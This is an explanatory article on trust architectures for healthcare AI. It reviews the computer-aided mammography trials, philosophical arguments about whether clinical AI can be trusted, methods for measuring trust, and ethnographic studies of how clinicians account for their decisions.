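# Trust architectures for AI in healthcare: explanation, documentation, data and governance as one system

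## Clinical AI and the mammography study behind the idea

A trust architecture is the set of technical and human arrangements that an organisation makes to support and sustain trust in an AI system. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield defined the idea this way in *Holding AI to Account* (2022), after some twenty years of studying new technology in hospitals, and published a journal version in 2023. They were writing about clinical AI, which is software that learns from data and gives clinicians or patients a finding, a risk score, a recommendation or text for use in care.

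Image reading is the most established use of clinical AI. Anichini et al. (2024) studied radiologists who were adopting AI for chest X-rays and mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and describe adoption as accelerating in public and private institutions across Europe. Other systems scan ward patients' records and alert staff when someone looks likely to deteriorate. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft clinical notes, summarise long records and answer questions from doctors and patients.

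Most of these systems are hard to inspect. The first decision aids in medicine applied rules written by experts, so a doctor who disagreed with the output could at least look for the rule responsible. Today's systems mostly rely on deep learning, which adjusts many numerical weights, often millions, until the outputs match the training examples. No single weight stands for a clinical reason, so an engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network flagged one film and passed the next. Procter and colleagues note that even the people who build such systems often cannot explain them, and they attribute the current interest in explanation techniques to this opacity.

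The tool that features most in their argument is much older, dating from around 2000. It did one narrow job and was opaque in a simple way, because it marked X-rays without giving reasons. Procter and Rouncefield both took part in the research on it, which combined a clinical trial, follow-up experiments and weeks of watching people use it.

### The tool and the trial

In breast screening, an expert reader looks at a woman's mammograms and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Cancers are rare and sometimes faint. In *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography*, Hartswood (1999) reported 6.3 cancers per thousand UK women at a first screening visit and 3.4 per thousand at later ones, and noted that overlapping tissue can hide or imitate a tumour. Many UK clinics have two people read each case to avoid missing cancers. As a further safeguard, a computer-aided detection tool analyses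 a digitised mammogram and places marks, called prompts, on areas that deserve a second look.

R2 ImageChecker, from the Californian company R2 Technology, was a tool of this kind. Judging it requires two measures, sensitivity and specificity. A reader's sensitivity is the proportion of cancers that the reader recalls, and a reader's specificity is the proportion of normal cases that the reader does not recall. A reader who recalled every woman would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither measure means much alone. For the tool, both measures are based on marks instead of recalls. Earlier tests had put its sensitivity at around 90%, with an average of 2.06 prompts, or marks, per case. Since very few women at screening have cancer, the great majority of those prompts would be false, meaning that the marked area contains no cancer.

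*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial funded by the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme. Fifty readers from five English screening centres took part: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each read the same 180 cases twice, once with computer prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in an order randomised for each reader. Sixty of the cases were cancers, including 20 that screening had originally missed. Readers had the films on a normal viewer and a paper printout beside them, which showed the prompts in the prompted sessions. They were told to study the films as usual and then pay particular attention to any marked area.

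The prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. The same team then ran a second experiment under conditions that favoured the tool. It used 35 readers and 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, and the team gave preference to cancers that the tool had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but both gains fell just short of statistical significance. The results are compatible with a small real benefit but not a large one, since the upper limit of the confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points.

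The tool found most cancers but barely helped readers, who missed a quarter of them. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) calculated from the first experiment's data how much the tool could have helped. Without prompts, the 50 readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers (six of the possible 3,000 are absent from the data) and got 741 of them wrong. In 314 of those misses, the tool had marked the cancer in the right place. If every reader had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise decided as before, misses would have dropped to 427, from 24.7% of decisions to 14.3%. When readers did have the prompts, they missed 724.

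### What the average concealed

The data do not fit the idea that readers stopped looking at the prompts because they had seen so many false ones. Alberdi and colleagues sorted the decisions by whether the tool's output was correct for the case, then counted how often a reader changed their decision on the same case between the two sessions. In the table, a wrong decision on a cancer case is a miss and a wrong decision on a normal case is a needless recall.

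| Cases | Wrong without prompts | Wrong with prompts | Decisions better with prompts | Decisions worse with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the tool marked in the right place | 14.0% | 12.4% | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers that the tool left unmarked or marked only in the wrong place | 57.1% | 59.4% | 73 | 89 |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% | 220 | 202 |
| Normal cases with no prompt | 15.5% | 9.7% | 103 | 42 |
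| Normal cases with at least one false prompt | 18.9% | 20.0% | 443 | 495 |
| All normal cases | 18.3% | 18.2% | 546 | 537 |

Readers sometimes change their minds when they see the same film twice without help, so the changes alone don't show that the tool influenced them. But the changes leaned in opposite directions depending on whether the tool was right or wrong. This held for both cancers and normal cases, and the difference was larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.027 for cancers, and far smaller for normal cases). The prompts moved readers in both directions, and the effects cancelled out in this mix of cases. A clinic with a different mix might see a net gain or loss.

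The table also supports a more mundane explanation for the disappointing result: the tool did best on cancers that readers mostly found without it. Unaided readers missed 57% of the cancers that the tool got wrong but only 14% of those it marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to tune such a tool towards the cases that readers tend to miss, even if its overall accuracy doesn't improve.

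Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the same data to find which readers the prompts helped and which they hindered. They scored each reader by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so that random recalling scores zero and perfect reading scores one. Prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 lower-scoring readers on the 45 easier cancers, but cut it by 14.5 points for the six best readers on the 15 hardest. That is roughly 32 more cancers recalled in about 1,980 readings for the first group, and 13 more missed in 90 for the second. These effect sizes should be treated with caution because the researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing the data, the stronger group had only six readers, and the original trial team had found no evidence that the tool affected stronger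 and weaker readers differently.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, found better evidence that readers reacted to prompts by going back to the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious spot. They entered 2,889 of these reports into a database and compared the marks, feature by feature, for the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. A correct prompt raised the chance that a reader would judge a cancerous area suspicious by about two percentage points. Where the tool gave no correct prompt, that chance fell by almost four points. False prompts raised the chance that a reader would call a harmless area suspicious by about five points. In about 13.5% of the recalls in these cancer cases, the reader had picked out the wrong feature, so the apparent success was an accident.

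### A test set full of the tool's mistakes

The trial had too few outright failures by the tool to study, as each set of 60 cases included only one or two cancers with no prompt anywhere. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The tool had got 20 of the cancers wrong, placing no prompt at all on nine and marking only the wrong areas on eleven. Twenty readers from the original trial read this set with the prompts, and nobody warned them that the tool would do much worse than before.

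Readers using the tool recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for prompted readers in the trial. The cases might simply have been very hard, so the researchers added a comparison group they had not planned. These 19 other readers read the same films without prompts and recalled 68%. Six of the more experienced readers in this second group then reviewed the cancers, and based on their judgements the researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. On the remaining 24, sensitivity was 61% with the tool and 73% without it. The gap was widest for cancers that the tool had left unmarked. Readers with the tool recalled 33% of these and readers without it 54%, though this comparison rested on only five cases after the exclusions.

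The two groups were made up of different readers, who had not been randomly assigned. Seniority does not obviously explain the difference, since 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with only six of the 19 without it. But the readers with the tool also did worse on the ten cancers that it had marked correctly (81% against 90%), and they recalled fewer healthy women (a specificity of 90% against 86%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would be expected if that group were more reluctant to recall anybody. That reluctance could account for part of the 12-point gap, but it explains less well why the gap was 21 points on unmarked cancers and nine points on correctly marked ones. The experiment is decent evidence that missing prompts can mislead experts, but it does not show how often this happens in a clinic, where no tool on sale misses two cancers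 in three.

The tool's makers meant readers to attend only to the prompts that were there, but Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers also took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Going by the decision counts, only about 21 of the trial's 120 normal cases had no prompt, and the whole trial contained at most six unmarked cancers. An unmarked case was therefore normal at least three times in four, so a reader who saw a missing prompt as a sign of a normal case was usually right. Relying on missing prompts helped with doubtful normal cases, which accounts for the drop in needless recalls from 15.5% to 9.7%, but it did harm when the unmarked case was a subtle cancer.

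On this account, readers had often seen the abnormality but were unsure about it, and they dismissed it because the computer had not marked it. Research on automation in aviation describes another mechanism, in which people look less carefully when no alarm sounds. Alberdi and colleagues could not rule that out, but they found no sign of it in their data. The remedy depends on the mechanism, because inattentive readers need warnings to stay vigilant, while readers who treat a missing prompt as evidence need to know how strong that evidence is. The researchers even doubted whether telling readers to ignore missing prompts made sense, since a missing prompt did carry information.

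Only ten readers, half of those with the tool, filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Five of them rated the prompts as more useful than in the original trial because there were fewer distracting ones, even though the tool had just failed on two-thirds of the cancers.

### How readers explained the tool to themselves

During the trial, ethnographers, who study work by watching it closely, observed readers with the tool. The observations covered about a month, in both trial sessions and everyday screening. The researchers filmed readers at work, asked them to think aloud, and discussed the cases the readers had found difficult. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003) concluded from this work, in *‘Repairing’ the Machine*, that clinical trials of such tools fail to capture the social and collaborative side of medical work.

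Readers wanted to know what each prompt meant. The tool gave no explanation, so they supplied their own: it had reacted to overlapping shadows, a speck of dirt on the film or a harmless calcification. Sometimes they said they did not know why it had marked a spot. They also used prompts in a way that their instructions excluded. The makers intended the tool to draw attention to a feature and leave the verdict to the reader, but one reader, looking at dense tissue, remarked that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" and then decided to recall. Others cited the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. Alberdi and colleagues had inferred the same behaviour from the statistics. The two kinds of evidence are stronger together, because the statistics could not show what readers were thinking and a month of observation could not show how often this behaviour changed a decision.

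Over time each reader built up what the researchers called a "biography" of the tool, a remembered sense of what it would and would not mark. Readers would predict a prompt before they looked, find it there, and dismiss it because they had already judged the feature benign. This saved effort and was often right, but the trial data show that some prompts dismissed as false were correct. Each biography was one person's memory, based on the cases that person had seen and not on knowledge of how the software worked. Procter and colleagues expect any such memory to be partial and inaccurate, and they later proposed a shared written record, the system biography, in response.

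### Two descriptions of one tool

The 2005 and 2022 accounts of this research do not match, although Procter is an author of both. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) describe a commercial product meant to help readers notice things. Procter and colleagues (2022), citing the 2005 paper, describe a "prototype" that its designers meant to replace the first of the two radiologists who read each case.

Some of the background makes the later description less strange. The trial team did have a kind of replacement in mind. According to Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 report, the team wanted to find out whether less qualified staff using the tool could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Other British researchers were testing whether one reader with a computer could do the work of two. Cancer Research UK's *The CADET trial* (2008) describes an early study on old mammograms, in which one reader with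 a computer did as well as two doctors, and then a trial in live screening with more than 28,000 women. In each of these plans, a person used the tool and made the decision. The word "prototype" would suit an earlier system, PROMAM, the subject of Hartswood's thesis at Edinburgh, but that was also an attention aid, and neither paper mentions a mix-up.

The mismatch affects the argument because the two roles call for different standards. A first reader leaves notes that the second reader can understand and question, so a machine in that role ought to leave something comparable, and bare marks clearly fall short. The standard is lower for an attention aid, which only has to point. The observation that readers could not use the marks without explaining them somehow holds under either description.

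Procter and colleagues go further and say that the tool failed to show improvements in real-world settings, and never came into use, partly because it could not account for its behaviour. This is their interpretation, which the trial did not test. Every prompted session used the same unexplained marks, so nobody knows whether explanations would have helped readers do better. The trial team instead blamed the many false prompts, weak performance on subtle cancers, and the fact that the prompts could not help with the decision itself. The tool's errors also overlapped with the readers' errors, which would have limited its value even with good explanations. In 2005 Alberdi and colleagues had listed explanations on demand as one idea among several, but worried that an unreliable explanation feature might create problems of its own. Such tools did come into use in the United States, where computer-aided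 detection won approval, reimbursement and large-scale adoption, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

Procter and colleagues argue that even if the readers' trouble came from a poor tool, a more accurate one would still need explaining. Accuracy varies with the type of lesion, the data and the setting, and can drift over time, and these differences are hard to detect without some account of what the system is doing. They add that a clinician who acts on an output must be able to justify the decision to colleagues, however accurate the software is on average. This argument does not depend on the disputed claim about why ImageChecker failed. The follow-up experiment supports the first point rather well, since several experienced readers did not notice a steep fall in the tool's performance.

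### The definition

Procter and colleagues conclude that an on-screen explanation feature is not enough for trust on its own. They base this on this case and on observations of radiologists at work and of the meetings where cancer specialists agree a patient's treatment. They treat the feature as one part of a trust architecture for AI, which they define as "a configuration of technical and human infrastructure designed to support and sustain trust". The definition has four main elements.

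- Explanation techniques give reasons for a single output or describe how the system behaves as a whole.
- A system biography is a shared, growing record of how the system has behaved in use, case by case, with the outcomes and the notes of the people who used it.
- Data infrastructure supplies what staff need to measure the system's performance and to audit it.
- Governance procedures and protocols settle who checks the system, how and when, and what colleagues and regulators can expect to see.

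The authors class the governance procedures as human infrastructure and the other elements as technical, though staff will need new skills to work with any of them. They expect the procedures to take time to become routine, and they warn that validation and audit may offset some of the savings hospitals hope to get from AI.

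## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A trust architecture is meant to support trust, but in everyday speech "trust" can mean several things. A radiologist who says she trusts a mammography tool may mean that she acts on its prompts, that she feels confident in it, or that it is a good tool, and any of these can be true without the others.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever the user's attitude to it. Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something under risk, with an expectation that it will do what it should. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system, or in the people responsible for it, that make trust deserved, whether or not anyone trusts them.

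Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to review any patient whose deterioration score passes a threshold. One doctor has seen the score jump for patients who had only walked back from the bathroom. She has little faith in it, but she reviews every patient it flags. She relies on the tool completely but does not trust it, and the hospital's logs would show only her full compliance. Nickel (2022) similarly argues in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* that people who hand over a decision only because they have no better option are not showing trust.

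A colleague of hers might have the opposite problem. He trusts and uses a skin-lesion app because it looks polished and a friend recommended it, although nobody has tested it on patients like his and it often misses melanomas. The app does not deserve his trust. The same thing happens between people. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. People also withhold trust from those who deserve it, often out of prejudice.

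A person can trust a good system for the wrong reason. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* gives the example of a patient who follows a sound medication system only because it is convenient. He gets good advice, but he would also follow a bad system that was equally convenient.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability for the case at hand. In the mammography research, the absence of a prompt was much weaker reassurance in the later test set than in the original trial. Calibrated trust would have meant relying on it less, but readers had no sign that anything had changed.

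### The case against trusting machines

Many philosophers think that "trust in AI" is a confused idea. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley 2020) argues for this view in the following steps.

1. Trusting people takes more than relying on them. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. A patient in pain who returns to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years does trust her.
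2. The extra ingredient is goodwill or answerability. On some accounts, the person who trusts believes that the other has his interests at heart. On others, he thinks that the other ought to come through for him, and can blame her if she doesn't.
3. Clinical AI has neither. It has no motives, so it cannot bear anyone goodwill. Nor can it take the blame: if a system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.
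4. People can therefore rely on clinical AI, as they rely on the sun to rise in the east, but they cannot trust it.

Hatherley warns that if AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Patients would then depend on something they cannot trust for decisions that used to rest on a trusting relationship. The argument is about trust between individuals. Hatherley deliberately leaves aside trust in hospitals or in medicine as an institution, which is a large exclusion because few hospital patients depend on one doctor alone.

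Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, also prefer reliance to trust, but mainly because of the companies behind the software. Trust in a company can make sense, because a company is made up of people who could behave well or badly. But they object that governments and firms ask for trust before giving the public reasons for it, and that anyone who agrees becomes vulnerable by depending on the firm's goodwill. They point to care.data, an English scheme of 2013 for reusing GP records in research and for other purposes, which was withdrawn after people objected to the commercial partners and the loss of privacy. Officials often cite it as a warning about losing public trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues stress that nobody had taken the objections seriously.

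One proposal is to secure reliance through enforceable rules rather than start with trust. A firm that faces penalties has its own reasons to behave predictably, and patients know who must answer when something goes wrong. Trust might follow later, once the firms had earned it. The proposal's proponents report that English liability law seems to protect technology companies while leaving clinicians answerable for a system's defects. Enforceable rules wouldn't remove the need for trust entirely, because patients would still have to depend on regulators to write good rules and enforce them.

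### Replies that keep the machine as the object of trust

One way to answer Hatherley is to define trust less demandingly. Andrea Ferrario and co-authors, whose view Nickel summarises, say that a doctor trusts a system once she has used it enough to know its error patterns and stops checking it. This does happen, and hospitals should care about it. But Durán and Pozzi doubt that it differs from reliance, since people rely on many things without monitoring them. The definition also puts the whole burden on the doctor, who has only herself to blame if the system fails.

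*Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, gives a bolder reply by attributing a little agency to the machine. Its example is the Berlin key, which cannot be removed from the lock until the door is locked. It argues that the key is an agent in a thin sense because it helps to discipline the residents, and that an AI system built to pursue a purpose is one too. Durán and Pozzi object that agency this thin cannot carry responsibility, which is what the machine lacked in the first place.

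In *Medical AI*, a direct reply to Hatherley, Mainz (2023) borrows the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's view that calling an artificial agent trustworthy means believing it will do what it is supposed to do. This makes it easy to call software trustworthy, but it also seems to make trustworthiness a belief about the system, which Alemi's patients held, rather than a fact about it.

Mainz's stronger point is that the dispute may not matter. Patients and doctors want accurate and consistent outputs, so complaining that an algorithm is not trustworthy is like complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner. That seems right for a radiologist comparing two products, but less so for the family of a misdiagnosed patient, who want somebody to explain what happened and take responsibility.

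Mainz also denies that trust creates moral obligations. In his example, a dying Jehovah's Witness trusts his doctor not to tell his atheist wife that a transfusion from their daughter would save him. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust morally obliges the doctor to stay silent. The example weakens Hatherley's argument only to a limited extent, because even if a doctor's duties come from her profession and not from the patient's trust, she still has duties she can fail in, and software does not.

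### Replies that look behind the machine

Nickel accepts that software cannot bear moral obligations but still thinks clinicians can trust it. On his account, a clinician trusts an application when she is disposed to let it settle questions that matter in practice, because she expects that it will do the job well and that it ought to. It ought to because that is its function, just as a thermometer ought to give the right temperature. The people who design and deploy the application are obliged to make it work because they invite clinicians to trust it.

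The clinician has probably never met the application's developers, but Nickel argues that trust does not require acquaintance. Someone quarantined at home can come to trust whoever delivers the parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several. A harder problem is that good developers sometimes produce bad software, so trust in the developers does not carry over neatly to the product. Nickel answers that the clinician trusts the developers through the application, roughly as a listener forms a view of a composer through the music.

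Nickel and Hatherley disagree less than they seem to, since both place responsibility with people. They still disagree about whether anyone behind the system will answer for it. Nickel describes a moral obligation to do so, but the liability gap that Kerasidou and colleagues describe suggests that developers can often ignore it. Nickel and the definition of trust given above both allow trust in a machine, but somebody must still be accountable for it.

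### Trust in institutions

Sociologists have long treated trust as something that runs through institutions, and *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025) draws on two of them, Anthony Giddens and Niklas Luhmann. For Giddens, patients judge a health system largely by the people who represent it, so a doctor's manner affects trust in the whole system. Luhmann saw trust as a way of coping with complexity that lets people act when they cannot check everything themselves. On either view, a patient's trust in an AI reading depends heavily on the clinic that uses it.

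Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that people trust whole arrangements of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms, never a system alone. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and they favour long collaboration with communities over certifying a finished product. They note that people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may have good reason for mistrust. A hospital that finds low trust among one group of patients should therefore ask whether the mistrust is justified before trying to reduce it.

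For *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) gathered 18 experts who work with medical AI in Lausanne for three days in September 2022. Philosophers and computer scientists were the largest groups, and 16 of the 18 worked in Europe. The participants agreed on five examples, from diagnosis to the allocation of resources. Small groups then analysed each example in writing, using the same framework, which covered the setting, the people involved, the background that shapes their views, what makes the system trustworthy and the effects of trusting it.

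One AI system reports apparently normal chest X-rays by itself and sends the rest to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish films, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, so it almost never cleared an abnormal film but cleared only about a third of the normal ones. Patients never deal with this system directly, so any trust they place in it has to depend on their trust in the clinic, the manufacturer and the regulator.

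The panel concluded that regulation and design are critical, but that communication and good experiences with a system will contribute most to users' trust. This conclusion is informed opinion, not a measurement. The organisers chose the panel from people already working on the subject, and the panellists wrote the paper themselves.

In May 2022, Goisauf and colleagues held a smaller workshop in Berlin with 14 academics from law, medicine, data science and other fields, followed by a questionnaire of five open questions. Participants wanted confidence that a tool would perform as expected, but the researchers located trust itself in people and described trustworthiness as a process between tools, experts and institutions. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, reached much the same conclusion from two literature reviews and 13 interviews with developers, clinicians and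 patient representatives. The two papers share authors, a European cancer-imaging project and the Berlin workshop, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

In a patient survey covered in their review, men having prostate MRI scans readily accepted AI alongside a radiologist, but accepted AI on its own only if it clearly outperformed clinicians. When asked who should be responsible, they named the hospital first, then the radiologist, then the developer.

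### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that 57 of them measured trust and that 41 of the 57 used self-report, typically survey questions. Interviews and other qualitative methods were the next most common, followed by measures of behaviour and then measures of calibration.

The questions used to measure trust vary a good deal. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, asked each nurse to rate eight statements on a five-point scale. One statement was "I would rely on AI without hesitation." Full agreement would raise a nurse's trust score, but many ward managers would object to such reliance. The nurses' answers to the eight statements were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.944, where 1 is the maximum). This suggests the statements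 measure a single attitude, but it cannot show whether that attitude is sensible.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a 2026 questionnaire that scores trust and distrust separately, so researchers can tell whether a change increased trust in the advice or only reduced distrust. Its scores were more closely related to reliance than those from a general scale for trust in technology. Asking about trust in each case is a better starting point for measuring calibration, because researchers can compare the ratings with the AI's accuracy case by case. In *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening for Autism*, professionals watched a video, judged the risk of autism as low or high, and rated their trust in the AI's decision on that case from 1 to 7.

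People's stated trust in AI does not always match their willingness to accept it. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, men under monitoring for prostate cancer reported less trust in AI than in doctors but were very willing to have AI involved in their care. This may be reasonable if they expected a doctor to stay in charge.

Researchers can also measure reliance by observing behaviour. The simplest measure is how often a user's final decision agrees with the system's advice, but this includes cases where the user would have made the same decision without it. A better design records a first decision, shows the advice, and then records whether the user switches.

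How often doctors switch to a system's advice is not very informative unless someone checks which switches were right. Suppose two doctors each disagree with a system on 20 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in ten of them. Both doctors switch in ten cases, a rate of 50%. The first switches in nine of the cases where the system is right and one where it is wrong, and ends up with 18 correct decisions out of 20. The second switches in five cases of each kind and ends up with ten, as many as she had before seeing the advice. We also can't distinguish trust from obedience by behaviour alone, since a ward doctor who follows the advice because policy requires it would appear to trust the system.

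Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, doubt that a single trust score can guide designers. It is unclear what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, or whether the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 4 to 5. Most experiments last one session and carry no real risk, so they miss how trust changes with experience. The researchers suggest measuring trust in every relevant interaction around a system, such as those between patients, surgeons and data engineers in a fracture clinic, and combining the results over time. Alternatively, they suggest dropping trust scores and studying things that designers can improve directly, such as whether an explanation is useful. The second approach looks more practical because the first needs many measurements and an agreed way to combine them.

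Developers can raise trust scores without improving the system, so a higher score is not a success in itself. Nickel quotes advice to practitioners that presenting an AI "as a humanoid or a loyal pet" will help people to start trusting it, though this does not make its diagnoses more accurate. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, raise the same concern about explanations, since one that sounds plausible but misrepresents the system can produce misplaced confidence. In the mammography research, some readers rated the prompts as more useful after the session in which the tool had done much worse than before. If trust scores had been the measure of success, that session might have counted as an improvement.

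### Deserved trust and its signs

A trust architecture can reasonably aim for deserved trust, which requires both a system that is good enough for its task and users who can tell that it is. Nickel's test for any application is that there should be good reasons for letting it settle a particular question, that the clinician should have access to those reasons, and that its authority should have limits. A hospital that introduces a readmission score to help with discharge decisions, and then quietly uses it to compare doctors, fails the test even if the score is accurate.

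*Misplaced Trust and Distrust* describes two kinds of reasons to trust a medical AI system. Internal reasons come from the system's reasoning, when people can follow it and it matches sound clinical thinking. External reasons come from how the system behaves in a given setting, as shown by rigorous evaluation and regulation. Patients can rarely examine either, so they may have to go by a formal sign such as a regulator's approval.

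A sign of trustworthiness is useful only if an untrustworthy system would probably lack it. Polished design and confident marketing fail that requirement. Regulatory approval does better, but it is the same for every patient, so a doctor cannot use it to judge whether the system is reliable for a particular patient. If the developers trained the system only on populations unlike that patient's, the doctor may have good reason to distrust it despite the approval. Calibrated trust needs signs that change with the patient and the setting, and someone at the hospital has to produce and update them.

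## Accounts and accountability in clinical work

Hospital staff have long shown one another that their judgement deserves trust by writing reports, giving reasons when a colleague asks, and keeping records that others can check. Procter and colleagues call each of these an account, meaning anything that makes an action or output intelligible and answerable to others. Their case for trust architectures starts from how clinicians use accounts every day.

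### Three kinds of account

Formal accounts, such as minutes, written explanations and completed report forms, stay the same whoever reads them. Someone who was not present can use them months later, but they are hard to adapt because the writer cannot foresee every question.

A situated account fits a particular listener and moment. A radiologist may give one when a colleague asks why she recalled a patient, when she suspects the colleague has misunderstood, or as a commentary while she works. She would explain the same shadow differently to a trainee and to a surgeon, and if either looked puzzled she would try again. Software that did this would have to notice that someone needed a reason, understand the situation and choose a reason that suited it.

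Clinicians usually don't ask each other to explain what they are doing. When a radiologist picks up a magnifying glass, her colleagues understand why because they would do the same. Procter and colleagues call this natural accountability, a term from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, and think trust between people ultimately rests on it. They doubt software could ever fully replace a colleague in this respect, though designers could learn some of what clinicians take for granted by watching them work.

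Whether an account is good enough also depends on who reads it. In the 1950s Garfinkel and another sociologist, Egon Bittner, studied patient files at a psychiatric clinic in California and found that most of them lacked information that seemed important. The files were poor material for statistics, but the staff could use them well because they knew the patients, the colleagues who had written the entries and the way the clinic worked. Procter and colleagues take from this the idea of organisational accountability, which means being answerable to colleagues and the institution in the forms the institution recognises as proper.

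Bittner later wrote of "gambits of compliance", in which people justify their actions by appealing to rules and aims that everyone in the organisation knows. A nurse does this when she explains a delay by saying she was waiting for a second signature. She may be telling the truth, or she may have forgotten the task and found a respectable reason afterwards. Her colleagues will probably accept the explanation either way, so an acceptable account does not guarantee that the decision was good.

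### Two readers and one form

Procter and colleagues studied film reading in the UK breast screening programme, where two radiologists assessed each woman's mammograms. A reader compared two views of each breast, examined faint areas with a magnifying glass and measured features with her fingers. Specks of calcium are hard to judge. Harmless specks tend to be large, coarse and round, while those that accompany cancer are often so small that dense tissue hides them, and talcum powder or a calcified artery can look much the same. The reader worked through the possibilities until she could say what each feature was and why.

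She then recorded her view on a paper form that several people filled in. In the researchers' example, the radiographer who took the X-rays noted a pain in the left breast and arm that the GP thought was muscular. The first radiologist added the comment "new". The second attributed the feature to hormone replacement therapy. The first radiologist's one word was presumably enough, because the second knew that radiologists compare films with those from earlier visits to look for changes.

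Once completed, the form is a formal account that a manager, a lawyer or the woman herself might later want to examine. While the two radiologists are still working, it is closer to a situated account, because the first radiologist writes for a colleague with the same training. The older detection tool's prompts gave only part of such an account, because they marked an area as suspicious without giving reasons.

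Procter and colleagues describe the two assessments as independent, and say that people can trust a finding when two experts give similar accounts of it. The form slightly weakens that independence, because the second radiologist can read the first one's comment. Comments can help a colleague understand a decision, but one with faulty reasoning can pass on a mistake. Some screening programmes hide the first reader's decision for this reason, and others show it. Designers of AI face the same choice, because persuasive reasons make an output harder to judge independently.

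### The team meeting

The researchers also observed multidisciplinary team meetings at a breast cancer clinic. The study was meant to inform a new version of the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a score that predicts a patient's outlook from tumour size, grade and other features.

The meetings took place before the day's clinic and followed a printed list of patients. For each patient, the responsible clinician gave a short history. A radiologist then described the images, shown on screens everyone could see. A pathologist summarised the tissue findings and handed over a printed report. The clinician proposed a next step, sometimes after discussion, and wrote the decision on a standard record. Nurses and administrators noted it on their own forms.

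Anyone with relevant knowledge could speak in the meetings. Nurses added details about the patient's life, administrators corrected errors in the record, and a surprising result could start a debate. Procter and colleagues also noticed that people learned from listening. After enough meetings, a nurse knows what a competent reading of a mammogram sounds like and can question one that sounds wrong, even though she can't read a mammogram as well as a radiologist.

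AI outputs have no established place in this order of speaking. Someone would have to present them, and someone else would need to be able to challenge them. The researchers leave open whether the clinician presenting the case should adapt an output for the nurses and surgeons in the room, or whether designers should build the adaptation into the system. The prognostic score fitted in more easily because anyone who doubted it could check the size and grade that went into it, whereas a deep-learning score for a whole image has no such separate inputs to check.

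These observations are of a few UK teams, and some date from when hospitals still used film and paper. The researchers chose them from their wider fieldwork to illustrate their view. They show in convincing detail that clinicians put a lot of effort into being answerable, but not how often an account changed a decision or whether teams that give better accounts treat patients better.

### The argument from accountability

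Procter and colleagues use these studies to argue that AI systems must be accountable too. Their argument has three premises.

1. Clinicians must answer for their decisions in forms that their organisation accepts.
2. When a clinician acts on an AI output, the output becomes material for that answer.
3. If the output comes without grounds, the clinician has to supply them.
4. A usable system must therefore provide accounts of its behaviour.

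Clinicians have a duty to answer for their work, but organisations accept evidence other than explanations. The NHS breast screening programme, for example, monitors and audits its radiologists' results, so they answer for their work partly through those results and are not expected to write an explanation for every normal film.

Clinicians can use an AI output to account for a decision only if they see it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the software's score passed a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The two readers had no AI output to explain, but the people at the conference had to discuss examinations that neither reader had flagged. Other systems set the number of readers before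 anyone looks at the examination. In those systems, the person who chose the threshold has more to answer for than the reader.

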